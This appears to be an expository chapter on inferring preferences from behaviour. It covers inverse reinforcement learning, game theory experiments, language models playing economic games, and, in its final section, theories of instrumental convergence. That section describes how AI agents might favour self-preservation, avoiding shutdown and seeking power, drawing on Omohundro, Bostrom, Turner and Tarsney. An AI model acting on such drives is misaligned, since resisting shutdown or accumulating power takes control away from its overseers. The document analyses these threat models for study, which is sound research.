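An observer can answer some questions without separating options from preferences. All three explanations of the commuter's record predict 20 per cent for next month if nothing changes. *Unobserved Consideration and Consumer Welfare* (Bhattacharya and Martin, 2026) proves that some questions about price changes can be answered this way too. Britain, for example, began charging 20 per cent tax on private-school fees in January 2025. An economist who knows how families' choices of school respond to fees and income can work out how much money would compensate them for the tax without knowing which schools were on each family's shortlist, as long as the tax doesn't change the shortlists.

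### When the agent may be a bad planner

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring a reward function from behaviour in a known environment. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published one of the first methods in 2000. Ambiguity was a problem from the start, because many reward functions make the same policy optimal, and a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, a robot that minimises seconds behaves exactly like one that minimises minutes. More observations can remove much of the rest. Suppose a robot minimises minutes plus $w$ times the charge used. An observer who sees it take the park both with 10 units and with 12 knows that $w$ is between 1.25 and 4. If the robot still takes the park after a new traffic scheme cuts the road journey from 20 minutes to 16, $w$ must also be below 2.

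These calculations assume that the robot reliably takes the route with the best score. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes an agent as a pair: a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all the agent's skill and biases. A pair fits the observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$. Any reward function can fit any policy, because there is always a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward. The paper also assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the agent for longer can't help.

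An obvious reply is to choose the simplest pair. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails because of pairs such as these:

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for the fast robot |
|---|---|---|
| follows $\pi$ whatever the reward | zero everywhere | It wants nothing and follows a fixed list of turns. |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action in $\pi$, 0 for the rest | It wants to make exactly the turns it makes. |
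| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action in $\pi$, 0 for the rest | It wants to avoid every turn it makes. |
| the true planner, reversed | the true rewards, reversed | It wants to be slow and plans for the opposite. |

They call the first three degenerate. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and the argument runs as follows:

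1. Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. A programmer who has the policy needs only a few more lines to write any of the degenerate pairs.
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any pair that fits.
4. The reversed pair adds only two minus signs to the true one, so it is about as simple as the true one.
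5. A realistic pair for a human being has to specify how strong each bias is, which the policy alone doesn't settle, so it is more complicated than the degenerate pairs.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the true pair is a single character. The argument therefore applies only to languages in which basic operations, such as inserting a minus sign, are short. Step 5 is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support by pointing out that people disagree about which behaviour is rational and may change their minds about it.

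The result is a bigger problem for someone who wants to help an agent than for someone who wants to predict it. The reversed pair gives the same forecast as the true pair in every environment, because the minus signs always cancel, but an assistant who believed the reversed pair would try to make the fast robot late. The forecasts differ only if somebody alters the planner. Under the reversed pair, the robot wants to be slow, so repairing its planning would make it slower. The degenerate pairs are bad for prediction too, because they only restate the known policy and give no reason to expect the robot to use a new bridge.

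People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that observation alone can't supply them. The infants' expectation that a ball will take the efficient path looks like an early example of such an assumption.

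### Changing the options and watching the search

The most direct way to separate options from preferences is to change the options. Once a daily service starts, the commuter will take about 4, 10 or 20 trains in a month of 20 working days, depending on which row of the table was right. Testers of AI agents can change an agent's options deliberately, but economists usually have to wait for somebody else to change people's options. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) cites a 2016 study in which Gaynor, Propper and Seiler used a change in the rules to find out which hospitals patients had been considering. It also proves that records from several markets can be enough to identify preferences uniquely, provided the records show how often each set of options occurs as well as how often people choose each option.

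*Price-Based Attention and Welfare* (2025) describes a result by Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, who showed that price changes can separate preferences from attention under two specific models of attention. They look for asymmetry in how people respond to price changes. If people consider every option and their income doesn't affect which one they prefer, adding a dollar to the bus fare changes train use by as much as adding a dollar to the train fare changes bus use. Bhattacharya and Martin show that the income condition is essential. In their counterexample, everyone considers every option, but the two responses differ because money left over is worth more to people who choose the first option. An asymmetry is therefore evidence of inattention only if the analyst has other reasons to think that income doesn't matter. Bhattacharya and Martin also show that the responses can match when people consider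 only some of the options.

A very large subsidy could reveal how often people consider an option, because almost everyone who considered it would choose it. If someone paid the commuter $500 per train journey, she would take the train on 100, 40 or 20 per cent of days, depending on which of the three rows applies. This works well when the option is missing because the train isn't running. If she normally forgets about the train, the offer would probably remind her, so her response would reveal little about her usual mornings.

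Past choices can help when an observer can't change anything. If a shopper's options stay the same all year, every chocolate bar she buys that year must have been among them. Crawford and colleagues call the collection of bars she bought a *sufficient set*. In some standard models, the relative odds of two options don't depend on what else is available, so an analyst can estimate her tastes from this collection alone. The alternative is to add up Manski's formula over every possible set of options, and 20 products can form more than a million sets. But the sufficient set doesn't show how the shopper came to have those options, so the analyst can't use it to predict what she would buy if a shop gave her others.

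Observing the search is often better still. A log of the routes a robot evaluated shows whether it rejected the park or never examined it. For people, researchers can track eye movements or clicks, or ask what crossed their minds, as Morris and colleagues did with dinners. Cheung and colleagues note that such measurements are often expensive, unavailable or hard to link to choices, and propose using records of what people were shown. Suppose a travel app displays the train on 80 per cent of mornings, and the commuter would always take it if she considered it, but she takes it on only 20 per cent of mornings. The display can have made her consider the train on at most a quarter of the mornings it appeared, since otherwise she would have taken it more often. This is an upper limit on the display's effect. To find a lower limit, researchers have to assume more about how attention works without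 the display.

### Estimating how much an agent computes

Many methods of inverse reinforcement learning allow for mistakes by assuming that agents choose better actions more often than worse ones. This works badly when people make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose an observer thinks that Professor Procrastinate would miss a given deadline with probability 0.2 if she wanted to write the review, and 0.9 if she didn't. One missed deadline multiplies the odds that she doesn't want to by 4.5. Ten in a row multiply them by about 3.4 million if the observer treats the misses as independent. The observer will become almost certain that she doesn't want to write the review, when she may want to but procrastinate every time.

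Researchers can instead treat the agent's limits as a second unknown. If $b$ is its computing budget, such as the number of routes it can compare, and the observer's initial beliefs about $R$ and $b$ are independent, Bayes' rule becomes

$$P(R, b \mid A, E) \propto P(A \mid R, b, E)\,P(R)\,P(b).$$

In the district with six routes, the times down the robot's list were 21, 18, 19, 16, 18 and 13 minutes. Suppose the robot takes the fourth route, through the market and the mill. Several combinations of goal and search method would explain this, and closing the street between the market and the mill separates most of them:

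| Possible explanation | Route after the closure |
|---|---|
| It wants speed and compares the first four open routes. | church and school, 18 minutes |
| It wants speed and compares the first five. | station and tunnel, 13 minutes |
| It accepts the first route under 17 minutes. | station and tunnel, 13 minutes |
| It compares everything but insists on passing the market. | market and school, 19 minutes |

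To separate the middle two, the observer could reopen the street and list the market-and-mill route first and the tunnel route second. The robot that compares five routes would take the tunnel, while the one with a cut-off would take the first route listed.

Changing the order of events can also show which of the two was at work in people. In Huys and colleagues' box game, someone may refuse to lose 70 pence to win 140 on the next move. They may feel losses more than twice as strongly as gains, or they may stop looking ahead when they see the loss. If the 140-pence gain came first and the loss second, a person who felt losses that strongly would still refuse, but one who only stops looking ahead at losses would accept.

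Armstrong and Mindermann found little research on inferring how well agents reason. Among the exceptions, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) estimated people's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015) estimated how far ahead players planned in simple economic games. Such models can detect only the limits their designers included. A model that allows for short-sightedness but not for forgetting will attribute forgetful behaviour to short-sightedness or an odd preference. Resource-rational analysis might narrow the list of possible biases by assuming that people's biases were once good uses of limited computing power. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely difficult in practice, and they object that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

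## What changes when other agents are choosing too?

So far the delivery robot has had the streets to itself. Now a second robot leaves the depot at the same moment, and each can take either the road or the park. The road takes 20 minutes however many robots use it. The park path is narrow, so one robot gets through in 12 minutes, but two hold each other up and take 22. Each robot wants only to arrive quickly. The table gives the minutes for robot A, then for robot B:

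| | B takes the park | B takes the road |
|---|---|---|
| **A takes the park** | 22, 22 | 12, 20 |
| **A takes the road** | 20, 12 | 20, 20 |

Game theorists call a situation like this a *game*. Its rules specify who plays, what each player can do and what each combination of actions leads to, but not what anyone will do. To predict that, theorists add a *solution concept*, a theory of how players select their actions. The best known is *Nash equilibrium*, a combination of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own choice. It is an equilibrium for one robot to take the park and the other the road, because the robot in the park would lose 8 minutes by switching and the one on the road would lose 2.

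Either robot could be the one in the park, so there are two equilibria of this kind. In a third, each robot takes the park with probability 0.8. The park then takes $12 + 10 \times 0.8 = 20$ minutes on average, the same as the road, so neither robot can gain by changing. Even an observer who is certain that the robots are in equilibrium can't tell which of them will go through the park.

B's choice constrains A because it determines how long the route through the park takes. A mistake about how one player chooses can therefore lead to mistakes about the others. If B's map omits the park and A knows this, A will go through the park every time. An observer who doesn't know about the map and expects each robot to go through the park 80 per cent of the time will be wrong about both.

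### Two-thirds of the average

Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, studied a game that depends mainly on what players expect of each other. Each player names a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average. The average can't exceed 100, so the target can't exceed 66.7, and nobody has a good reason to guess higher. If everyone sees this, the target can't exceed 44.4, and if everyone sees that too, it can't exceed 29.6. Twelve rounds of this reasoning rule out every guess above 1. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess zero.

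Zero is a good guess only if the others reason the same way. A player who expects the others to guess at random, and so to average 50, should guess about 33. A player who expects the others to guess 33 should guess about 22, and one more step of this reasoning gives about 15. Economists call this *level-k reasoning*, where *k* is the number of steps.

Nagel ran the game with four groups of 15 to 18 students. The average first guess was 36.73, so the target was about 24.5. Nobody guessed zero, and a player who had worked out the equilibrium and done so would have lost to anyone with a guess between 1 and 48. Almost half the guesses were close to 33 or 22. About a quarter of all guesses were close to 22, which was nearly the best guess. A tenth were above 67.

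Each group played four rounds and saw all the guesses after each one. The group averages began between 33 and 40 and fell to between 3 and 17 by the last round. Nagel found that most students were not reasoning any further ahead in later rounds, even though their guesses were getting closer to the equilibrium. In every round, the most common guess was about two steps below the previous round's average. Two steps from an average of 27, for example, is 12. Guesses kept falling because the students applied much the same method to a lower average each time.

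*Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) reports a first-round average of 36.56, statistically indistinguishable from Nagel's. An earlier study using the same method with different participants found 43.93, so an observer also needs to know who is playing.

When only two people play the game of guessing two-thirds of the average, neither needs to predict the other's guess. Two-thirds of the average of two numbers is always nearer to the lower one, so a player who chooses zero can't lose. *Strategizing with AI* (Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which only 10 per cent of students and 37 per cent of the audience at conferences on economic and psychological decision-making chose zero. The others had missed this feature of the rules. Wrong beliefs about their opponents can't explain their choices,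 because zero is the best choice against any opponent.

### Mistakes that depend on their cost

McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, kept the idea of equilibrium but allowed players to make mistakes. In their model, players are more likely to take actions that pay more, but they don't always take the best one, and they expect the same of others. The most common version uses the *logit* rule. For a player with two actions, $D_1$ and $D_2$, it is

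$$P(D_1) = \frac{e^{\lambda \pi_1(p)}}{e^{\lambda \pi_1(p)} + e^{\lambda \pi_2(p)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\lambda[\pi_1(p) - \pi_2(p)]}}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the other player takes $D_1$, and $\pi_1(p)$ and $\pi_2(p)$ are the average payoffs of the two actions given that probability. The *precision* $\lambda$ measures how strongly payoffs affect the choice. At $\lambda = 0$ the player takes each action with probability 1/2, and as $\lambda$ grows the player becomes almost certain to take the better action. In equilibrium the players' beliefs are correct, so if both follow the same rule, $p$ must equal $P(D_1)$.

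For the two robots, the park is better than the road by $20 - (12 + 10p) = 8 - 10p$ minutes. Solving $p = 1/(1 + e^{-\lambda(8-10p)})$ gives:

| Precision $\lambda$ | Probability that each robot takes the park |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 60% |
| 2 | 75% |
| very large | close to 80% |

The last row is the Nash equilibrium in which both robots randomise. A robot with a precision of 0.2 and no rival would take the park 83 per cent of the time, so the prospect of meeting a rival lowers the figure by 23 percentage points.

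A theory that allows for mistakes may explain any behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann found with irrational planners. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2007), Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok proved that the general form of this model can fit any behaviour in any game of this kind, because the analyst can choose how players misjudge their payoffs. Suppose an action worth 1 looks 2 better than it is nine times in ten, and 18 worse the other time. These errors average zero, but nine times in ten the player will choose the first action over one they correctly value at 2.

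Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, reply that economists almost always assume that the errors for different actions are independent and follow the same distribution. Under that assumption, a player with two actions must take the better one at least half the time. Researchers also normally fit one version of the model to all the treatments in an experiment. This is a good defence of the model as economists use it, but their experiments then test the assumption about errors along with the equilibrium.

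*Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions* (Goeree and Holt, 2001) showed how much the cost of a mistake can matter. In one of its games, the traveller's dilemma, two players each claim an amount from 180 to 300 cents without seeing the other's claim. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the higher claimant also pays the other a penalty. If both plan to claim 300, either can gain by claiming 299 instead and collecting the penalty. The same argument applies to every claim from 299 down to 181, so the only equilibrium is for both to claim 180.

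The theory predicts a claim of 180 cents whether the penalty is 5 cents or 180. About 80 per cent of participants claimed 180 when the penalty was 180 cents, but when it was 5 cents, about 80 per cent claimed 300.

To see why, suppose a player thinks the other will claim 300 with probability $p$ and 180 otherwise. With a penalty of $R$ cents, claiming 300 instead of 180 earns $120p - R$ cents more on average. When $R$ is 5, the high claim is better if $p$ exceeds 1 in 24, so even a slight doubt that the other will follow the equilibrium is enough to justify it. When $R$ is 180, the high claim is worse whatever $p$ is. An observer who calculated only the equilibrium would have been right about most people when the penalty was 180 and wrong about nearly everyone when it was 5.

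### Removing one's own options

An agent on its own can't gain by losing an option, provided it chooses well. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that an agent can gain this way when someone else sees the loss and responds to it. A negotiator who can't make a concession may get better terms than one who can, because the other side has to adjust.

Robot A's owner could use this idea by deleting the road from A's map and letting B know. This removes the bottom row of the table. B would now take 22 minutes through the park or 20 on the road, so it takes the road, and A gets through the park in 12 minutes. If both robots were randomising as in equilibrium before the deletion, A took 20 minutes on average, so losing a feasible plan saves it 8 minutes.

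The owner doesn't have to remove the road. A penalty worth 5 minutes each time A uses it would raise A's road time to the equivalent of 25 minutes, which is worse than a crowded park, so B could still conclude that A will take the park. Professor Procrastinate's cheque also made an option more expensive, but it would work even if no rival knew about it. A's commitment works only if B learns of it before choosing, believes that A's owner can't undo it, and responds sensibly. If B picks its route at random, A takes 17 minutes on average. If both owners delete the road at the same time, both robots spend 22 minutes in the park, the worst result in the table.

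### Choosing the rules

Schelling's negotiator changes the game as one of its players. *Mechanism design* is the study of how someone outside the game, such as a government or an auction house, should choose its rules to get a good result. The designer decides what players can do and what the consequences are, but has to predict what they will choose.

Suppose the city wants only one robot in the park at a time and sells the slot by sealed bids. The slot is worth $8 to A's owner and $5 to B's. If the winner pays their own bid, A's owner should bid just enough to beat B's owner, so the city can't predict the bids without knowing what the owners expect of each other. In 1961 the economist William Vickrey analysed a rule that avoids this problem, under which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid.

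Each owner should now bid exactly what the slot is worth to them. If A's owner bids $10 instead of $8, the result changes only when the rival bid is between $8 and $10, and then A's owner pays more than the slot is worth to them. If they bid $6, the result changes only when the rival bid is between $6 and $8, and then they lose a slot they could have bought for less than it is worth to them. The city can therefore expect the slot to go to the owner who values it most, whatever the owners believe about each other.

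This still assumes that the owners notice the best bid, and most people missed the equally safe choice in the two-player guessing game. Traders in Gode and Sunder's simulated double auction had less to work out, since they only had to avoid trading at a loss. A designer who isn't sure how clever the players will be may prefer rules like that auction's.

Other rules work because people are not purely selfish. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) describes the usual form of the *public goods game*, in which four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a shared pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 to each player, so the group gets 1.6 but the contributor loses 0.6. Selfish players would contribute nothing, but people typically start by contributing about half their tokens, then give less and less.

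Contributions rise if players can pay to punish one another after each round. Selfish players would never pay to punish anyone in the last round, so a designer who assumed selfishness would expect the rule to fail then, and in earlier rounds too if everyone foresaw this. The rule works because many people will pay to punish someone who gives too little.

### Language models as players

Language models mostly don't play these games as people do. Researchers can give a model the same rules and payoffs as a human participant, so a difference in play must come from how it chooses. Alekseenko and colleagues had five models from 2024 and 2025 play the guessing game under conditions copied from 16 earlier experiments with people, and collected 50 answers from each model in each condition. In Nagel's version, the average guesses were:

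| Player | Average guess |
|---|---|
| Nagel's students | 36.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o | 22.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.8 |

All five models guessed lower than the students. Since the students' target was about 24.5, the two GPT models would have done well against them, while Llama would have lost to anyone who guessed 22 or 33. The models adjusted their guesses to the opponents described in the prompt. Gemini's average guess was 0.4 against people who score highly on a test of careful thinking, and 24.9 against low scorers.

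In the two-player game, one choice can't lose, so the opponent shouldn't matter. But Llama's average choice was 18.7 against opponents described as students and 0.9 against those described as academics, so it was evidently responding to the description and had not found that choice. The models' choices also changed when Alekseenko and colleagues paraphrased the rules of Nagel's game. GPT-4o mini's average rose from 22.2 to 33.5, and Gemini's fell by half.

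A model's average can also be close to the human one for the wrong reason. Among Llama models of different sizes, the average in Nagel's game fell from 53 for the smallest to 18 for the largest. A model with 3 billion parameters averaged 38.7, near the students' 36.7. But random guesses average 50, so a model can get an average in this range with very little reasoning.

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including some from July 2026, against records of people playing the guessing game over several rounds. The most successful models won 17 per cent of their sessions. How good that is depends on the size of the group, since an average player wins one session in three in a group of three but one in 18 in a group of 18. GPT-5.4, a reasoning model, won 8 per cent, while the older GPT-4.1 won 17 per cent. GPT-5.4 may have done worse because it overestimated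 how much its opponents would reason.

The same benchmark measures how much answers vary. Averaged over nine tasks, including games and personality questionnaires, the best general-purpose models reproduced 53 to 70 per cent of the human standard deviation. Centaur, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, reproduced 93 per cent. A researcher who used a general-purpose model to forecast a crowd's answers would therefore tend to get too narrow a range, even if the average was about right.

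Teo tested Qwen 2.5 models of six sizes in the public goods game. People's contributions fall over the rounds, but the models' contributions stayed level or rose at every size. The models cooperated more when the game had no fixed end, as a strategic player might, but they kept contributing in the final round even when the instructions had announced it. Teo concludes that the models recall how to behave in a type of game instead of reasoning through the specific game they are playing. This may not hold for other models, because the 25 models in a benchmark Teo cites did stop cooperating in the last round.

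Rules designed for people can even have the opposite effect on models. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that when groups of models could pay to punish one another, final-round contributions fell in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, by as much as 53 per cent of the endowment. A designer who relied on the human results would have chosen the wrong rule for those four. The median model bought punishment in 97 per cent of its runs, and the models that spent most on it tended to have the largest falls in contributions. Two Qwen3 models never punished anybody, and their contributions didn't change.

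Other games give mixed results. People cooperate 20 to 50 per cent of the time in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but in the same experiments every model either cooperated far more often or never cooperated. Models behave more like people in the *ultimatum game*, where one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) cites several studies in which models, like people, rejected low offers unless the prompt told them to act as pure maximisers. In *matching pennies*, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, so the only safe strategy is to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) cites evidence that, unless the prompt asks them to randomise, models persistently favour one side, which an opponent could exploit.

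People expect language models to play differently from humans. In the experiment behind *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), participants in a three-player guessing game chose lower numbers against ChatGPT and Claude than against people, mainly because more of them chose zero, according to the abstract quoted by Schneier in *Human Trust of AI Agents*. They had overestimated the models, since the versions used, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, both guessed 50. When the closest guess wins, any number below 50 beats two guesses of 50, so participants could have beaten the models despite misjudging them.

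## Do most goals lead to the same means?

An observer may have to predict what an AI system will do without knowing its goals. Some researchers think this is partly possible because a few means, such as staying in operation or gaining resources, would help with almost any goal. This idea is called *instrumental convergence*. An agent pursues an *instrumental* goal for the sake of something else and a *final* goal for its own sake.

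In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain "drives", or tendencies that will be "present unless explicitly counteracted". Such systems would try to improve themselves, keep others from changing their utility functions, protect themselves from harm and acquire resources. Omohundro allowed for exceptions, including some systems that would want to change their own utility functions.

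*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) starts from the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, an observer who knows that a system is very intelligent can infer little about what it ultimately wants. Bostrom thought its means would be easier to foresee. He argued that some things would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. His list includes survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources, and later writers added power.

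### Useful means and likely choices

Bostrom infers what agents will probably do from what would be useful to them. Thorstad (2026) separates three claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. The first, *Goal Realization*, is that some means would help with a wide range of goals. The second, *Goal Pursuit*, is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those means. The third, *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*, is that they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. The first claim is about what plans would achieve, but the other two also depend on how agents choose plans.

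Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. Similarly, Gallow writes in *Instrumental Divergence* that a billionaire's wealth would be useful to him, but that he values it less than the time it would take to get, and that he would probably fail if he tried.

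Some people reply that a superintelligence could get resources with much smaller drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is assuming something about the agent's desires. This is a good answer for drawbacks such as guilt or lost leisure. It is weaker for the risk of failure, which can fall as an agent becomes more capable, whatever it wants.

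### Two doors

Suppose the delivery robot is leaving the depot for the last time and can go through one of two doors. The first leads down a corridor to a cupboard, where someone will switch the robot off for good. The second leads to a hall, from which the robot can take a permanent job at the hospital, the harbour or the library. The robot's reward depends only on where it ends up, and it always picks the outcome with the highest reward.

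An observer who knows nothing about the rewards might treat them as four independent draws from the same continuous distribution. Ties then have probability zero, and each outcome is equally likely to be the best. Shutdown is best one time in four, so the robot takes the second door three times in four, whatever the shape of the distribution. With 99 jobs beyond the hall, it would take that door 99 times in 100.

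The second door has this advantage because the robot can choose its job. If someone drew lots for the job instead, the robot would compare the reward for shutdown with the average reward for the three jobs. The robot would be equally likely to take either door for any reward distribution that is symmetric about its mean.

A cost can cancel the advantage too. Suppose rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and going through the hall costs the robot $c$. The chance that it still takes the second door is

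$$\tfrac34 - c + \tfrac{c^4}{4},$$

which is almost exactly one half when $c$ is 0.25.

The figure of three in four reflects the observer's ignorance of the robot's rewards. If training has given the robot a reward of 1 for shutdown and at most 0.5 for any job, it will take the first door every time. It could still reach any of the three jobs, but an observer who knows about the training should no longer use the figure.

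### What "most reward functions" means

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, generalised this kind of counting to Markov decision processes. (The lead author, Alex Turner, made a separate argument in 2026, success-conditioned convergence, which concerns plans that achieve a hard goal.) They described an agent's options by how often each policy would take it to each state. Following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ produces the *visit distribution*

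$$f^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, E[e_{s_t}].$$

Here $e_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at step $t$ and a 0 for every other state. The *discount rate* $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a robot that takes the first door has discounted visit counts of 1 for the depot, 0.9 for the corridor and 8.1 for shutdown. One that goes to work at the hospital has counts of 1 for the depot, 0.9 for the hall and 8.1 for the hospital. The value of a policy is the sum, over all states, of each state's count times its reward.

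Swapping the labels "corridor" and "hall", and "shutdown" and "hospital", turns the visit distribution for the first door into the one for the hospital. The second door's options therefore contain a copy of the first door's, plus the harbour and the library. No such swap would fit the second door's three options into the first door's single option.

Turner and colleagues proved that in cases like this the second door is optimal for "most" reward functions at every discount rate. A reward function's *orbit* is the set of all versions of it that give the same rewards to the states in a different order. They use "most" to mean that in every orbit, the second door is optimal for at least as many versions as the first.

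The proof uses the same swap. If a reward function favours the first door, swapping the labels gives one that favours the second. Different functions give different results when swapped, so at least as many functions favour the second door as the first. This allows a tie, so "most" can mean exactly half. But the second door has options left over, and Turner and colleagues show that in such cases strictly more functions favour it in at least some orbits. If the robot cares only about where it ends up and the four final rewards all differ, shutdown is best in 6 of their 24 possible orders and a job is best in the other 18.

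They also define the *power* of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,E\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big].$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest value the agent can get from state $s$ under reward function $R$, and the average runs over the reward functions the observer considers possible. The formula subtracts the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer influence. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the corridor has a power of 1/2, the average reward for shutdown, and the hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three rewards. An observer who was certain that the robot's only goal was to be switched off would assign the corridor more power than the hall.

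Exact copies of this kind are rare in complicated environments. Turner and colleagues also prove a result that is easier to use, for agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Applying it only requires comparing the situations in which an agent can end up. In Pac-Man, a player who runs into a ghost is stuck in one "game over" state, while one who stays alive can still reach thousands of others. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though most don't resemble the game's scoring.

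The result doesn't predict the agent's route. An agent may pass through a state where it has no reason to stay, and Turner and colleagues describe one environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They also conjecture, without proving it, that agents with long horizons would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. The theorem gives each version of a reward function equal weight. They acknowledge that designers instead try to choose good reward functions, but worry that designers may find it hard to choose one that gives no reason for harmful power-seeking.

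### Choosers that do not optimise

Real agents rarely find the best policy, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replaced optimality with a weaker condition. It applies to any process that makes a choice based on some setting, such as a reward function. The process is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes to another if rearranging the setting can turn a choice from the first set into a choice from the second. If $n$ different rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, then among all rearrangements of any given setting, at least $n$ times as many favour the second set as favour the first.

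For the two doors, $n$ is 3, because the observer can swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for any of the three jobs. That gives the ratio of 18 to 6 again. The chooser doesn't have to want high rewards. A robot that always picks the outcome with the *lowest* reward also takes the second door in 18 of the 24 orders, because shutdown has the lowest reward in only six.

The result does depend on what the process chooses between. A robot that picks one of the four outcomes at random takes the second door three times in four, while one that picks a door at random takes it half the time. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and turning the steering wheel at random. Some processes aren't retargetable at all. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a "stubborn" chooser that takes the same option under every setting, as a robot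 would if its program always sent it to the cupboard.

An agent's skill can also determine whether new rewards will change its behaviour. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. DQN, a well-known learning algorithm, explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so changing the rewards for items elsewhere can't make it leave. A better algorithm might reach three more rooms, one of which holds a sword. If a key in the first room earns more than the sword, the trained agent may stay for the key, but swapping the two rewards makes it leave for the sword. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world.

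Turner and Tadepalli's theorem extends the result to many kinds of chooser, but it counts settings and doesn't show how likely developers are to use each one. They also note that a trained system may not pursue the reward it received in training. Training with rewards changes a network but doesn't guarantee that it will try to maximise reward in new situations.

### Random agents and the limits of ranking by power

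Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, doesn't assume that agents add up discounted rewards. His agents maximise expected utility over final outcomes. A *random agent* is one whose utility function comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric, so exchanging the utilities of any outcomes leaves the probability unchanged.
- It is regular, so no range of utility functions is ruled out in advance.
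- The probability that the agent values every outcome equally is zero.

The utilities of different outcomes need not be independent. If two options are equally good, the agent picks one at random.

Tarsney measures power by the *lotteries* (probability distributions over outcomes) that an agent can bring about. Under his simplest definition, *inclusion*, one position gives more power than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. The hall would give the robot more power than the corridor in this sense if the robot could also switch itself off while in the hall.

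Tarsney proves that a random agent is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. Whatever the agent likes best in the smaller set is also in the larger one, so choosing the larger set never leaves it worse off. For any lottery found only in the larger set, some utility function makes it strictly better than everything in the smaller set. Small changes to that function preserve the preference, and regularity gives these nearby functions a positive probability. With four independent rewards, the robot would strictly prefer the hall three times in four. The rest of the time, shutdown would be best and the robot would pick a door at random, so it would choose the hall seven times in eight overall.

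His second definition, *interiority*, requires the larger set to extend beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose one position gives the robot an equal chance of each of three outcomes. A second position starts with the same chances but lets the robot shift up to 0.1 of probability from any outcome to any other. Unless it values all three equally, the robot can improve its prospects by shifting probability from a worse outcome to a better one. A random agent therefore chooses the second position with probability 1. With utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, for example, its expected utility rises from 0.5 to 0.6, so it would accept up to a one-in-six risk of the worst outcome to get into the second position.

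These results support some items on Bostrom's list. An agent that survives can usually do nothing, so if doing nothing has the same effects as being destroyed, survival leaves the agent at least as many lotteries to choose from. An agent that receives free information can ignore it and act as it would have anyway. Tarsney thinks the case for resources is weaker, because it assumes that resources help with any goal.

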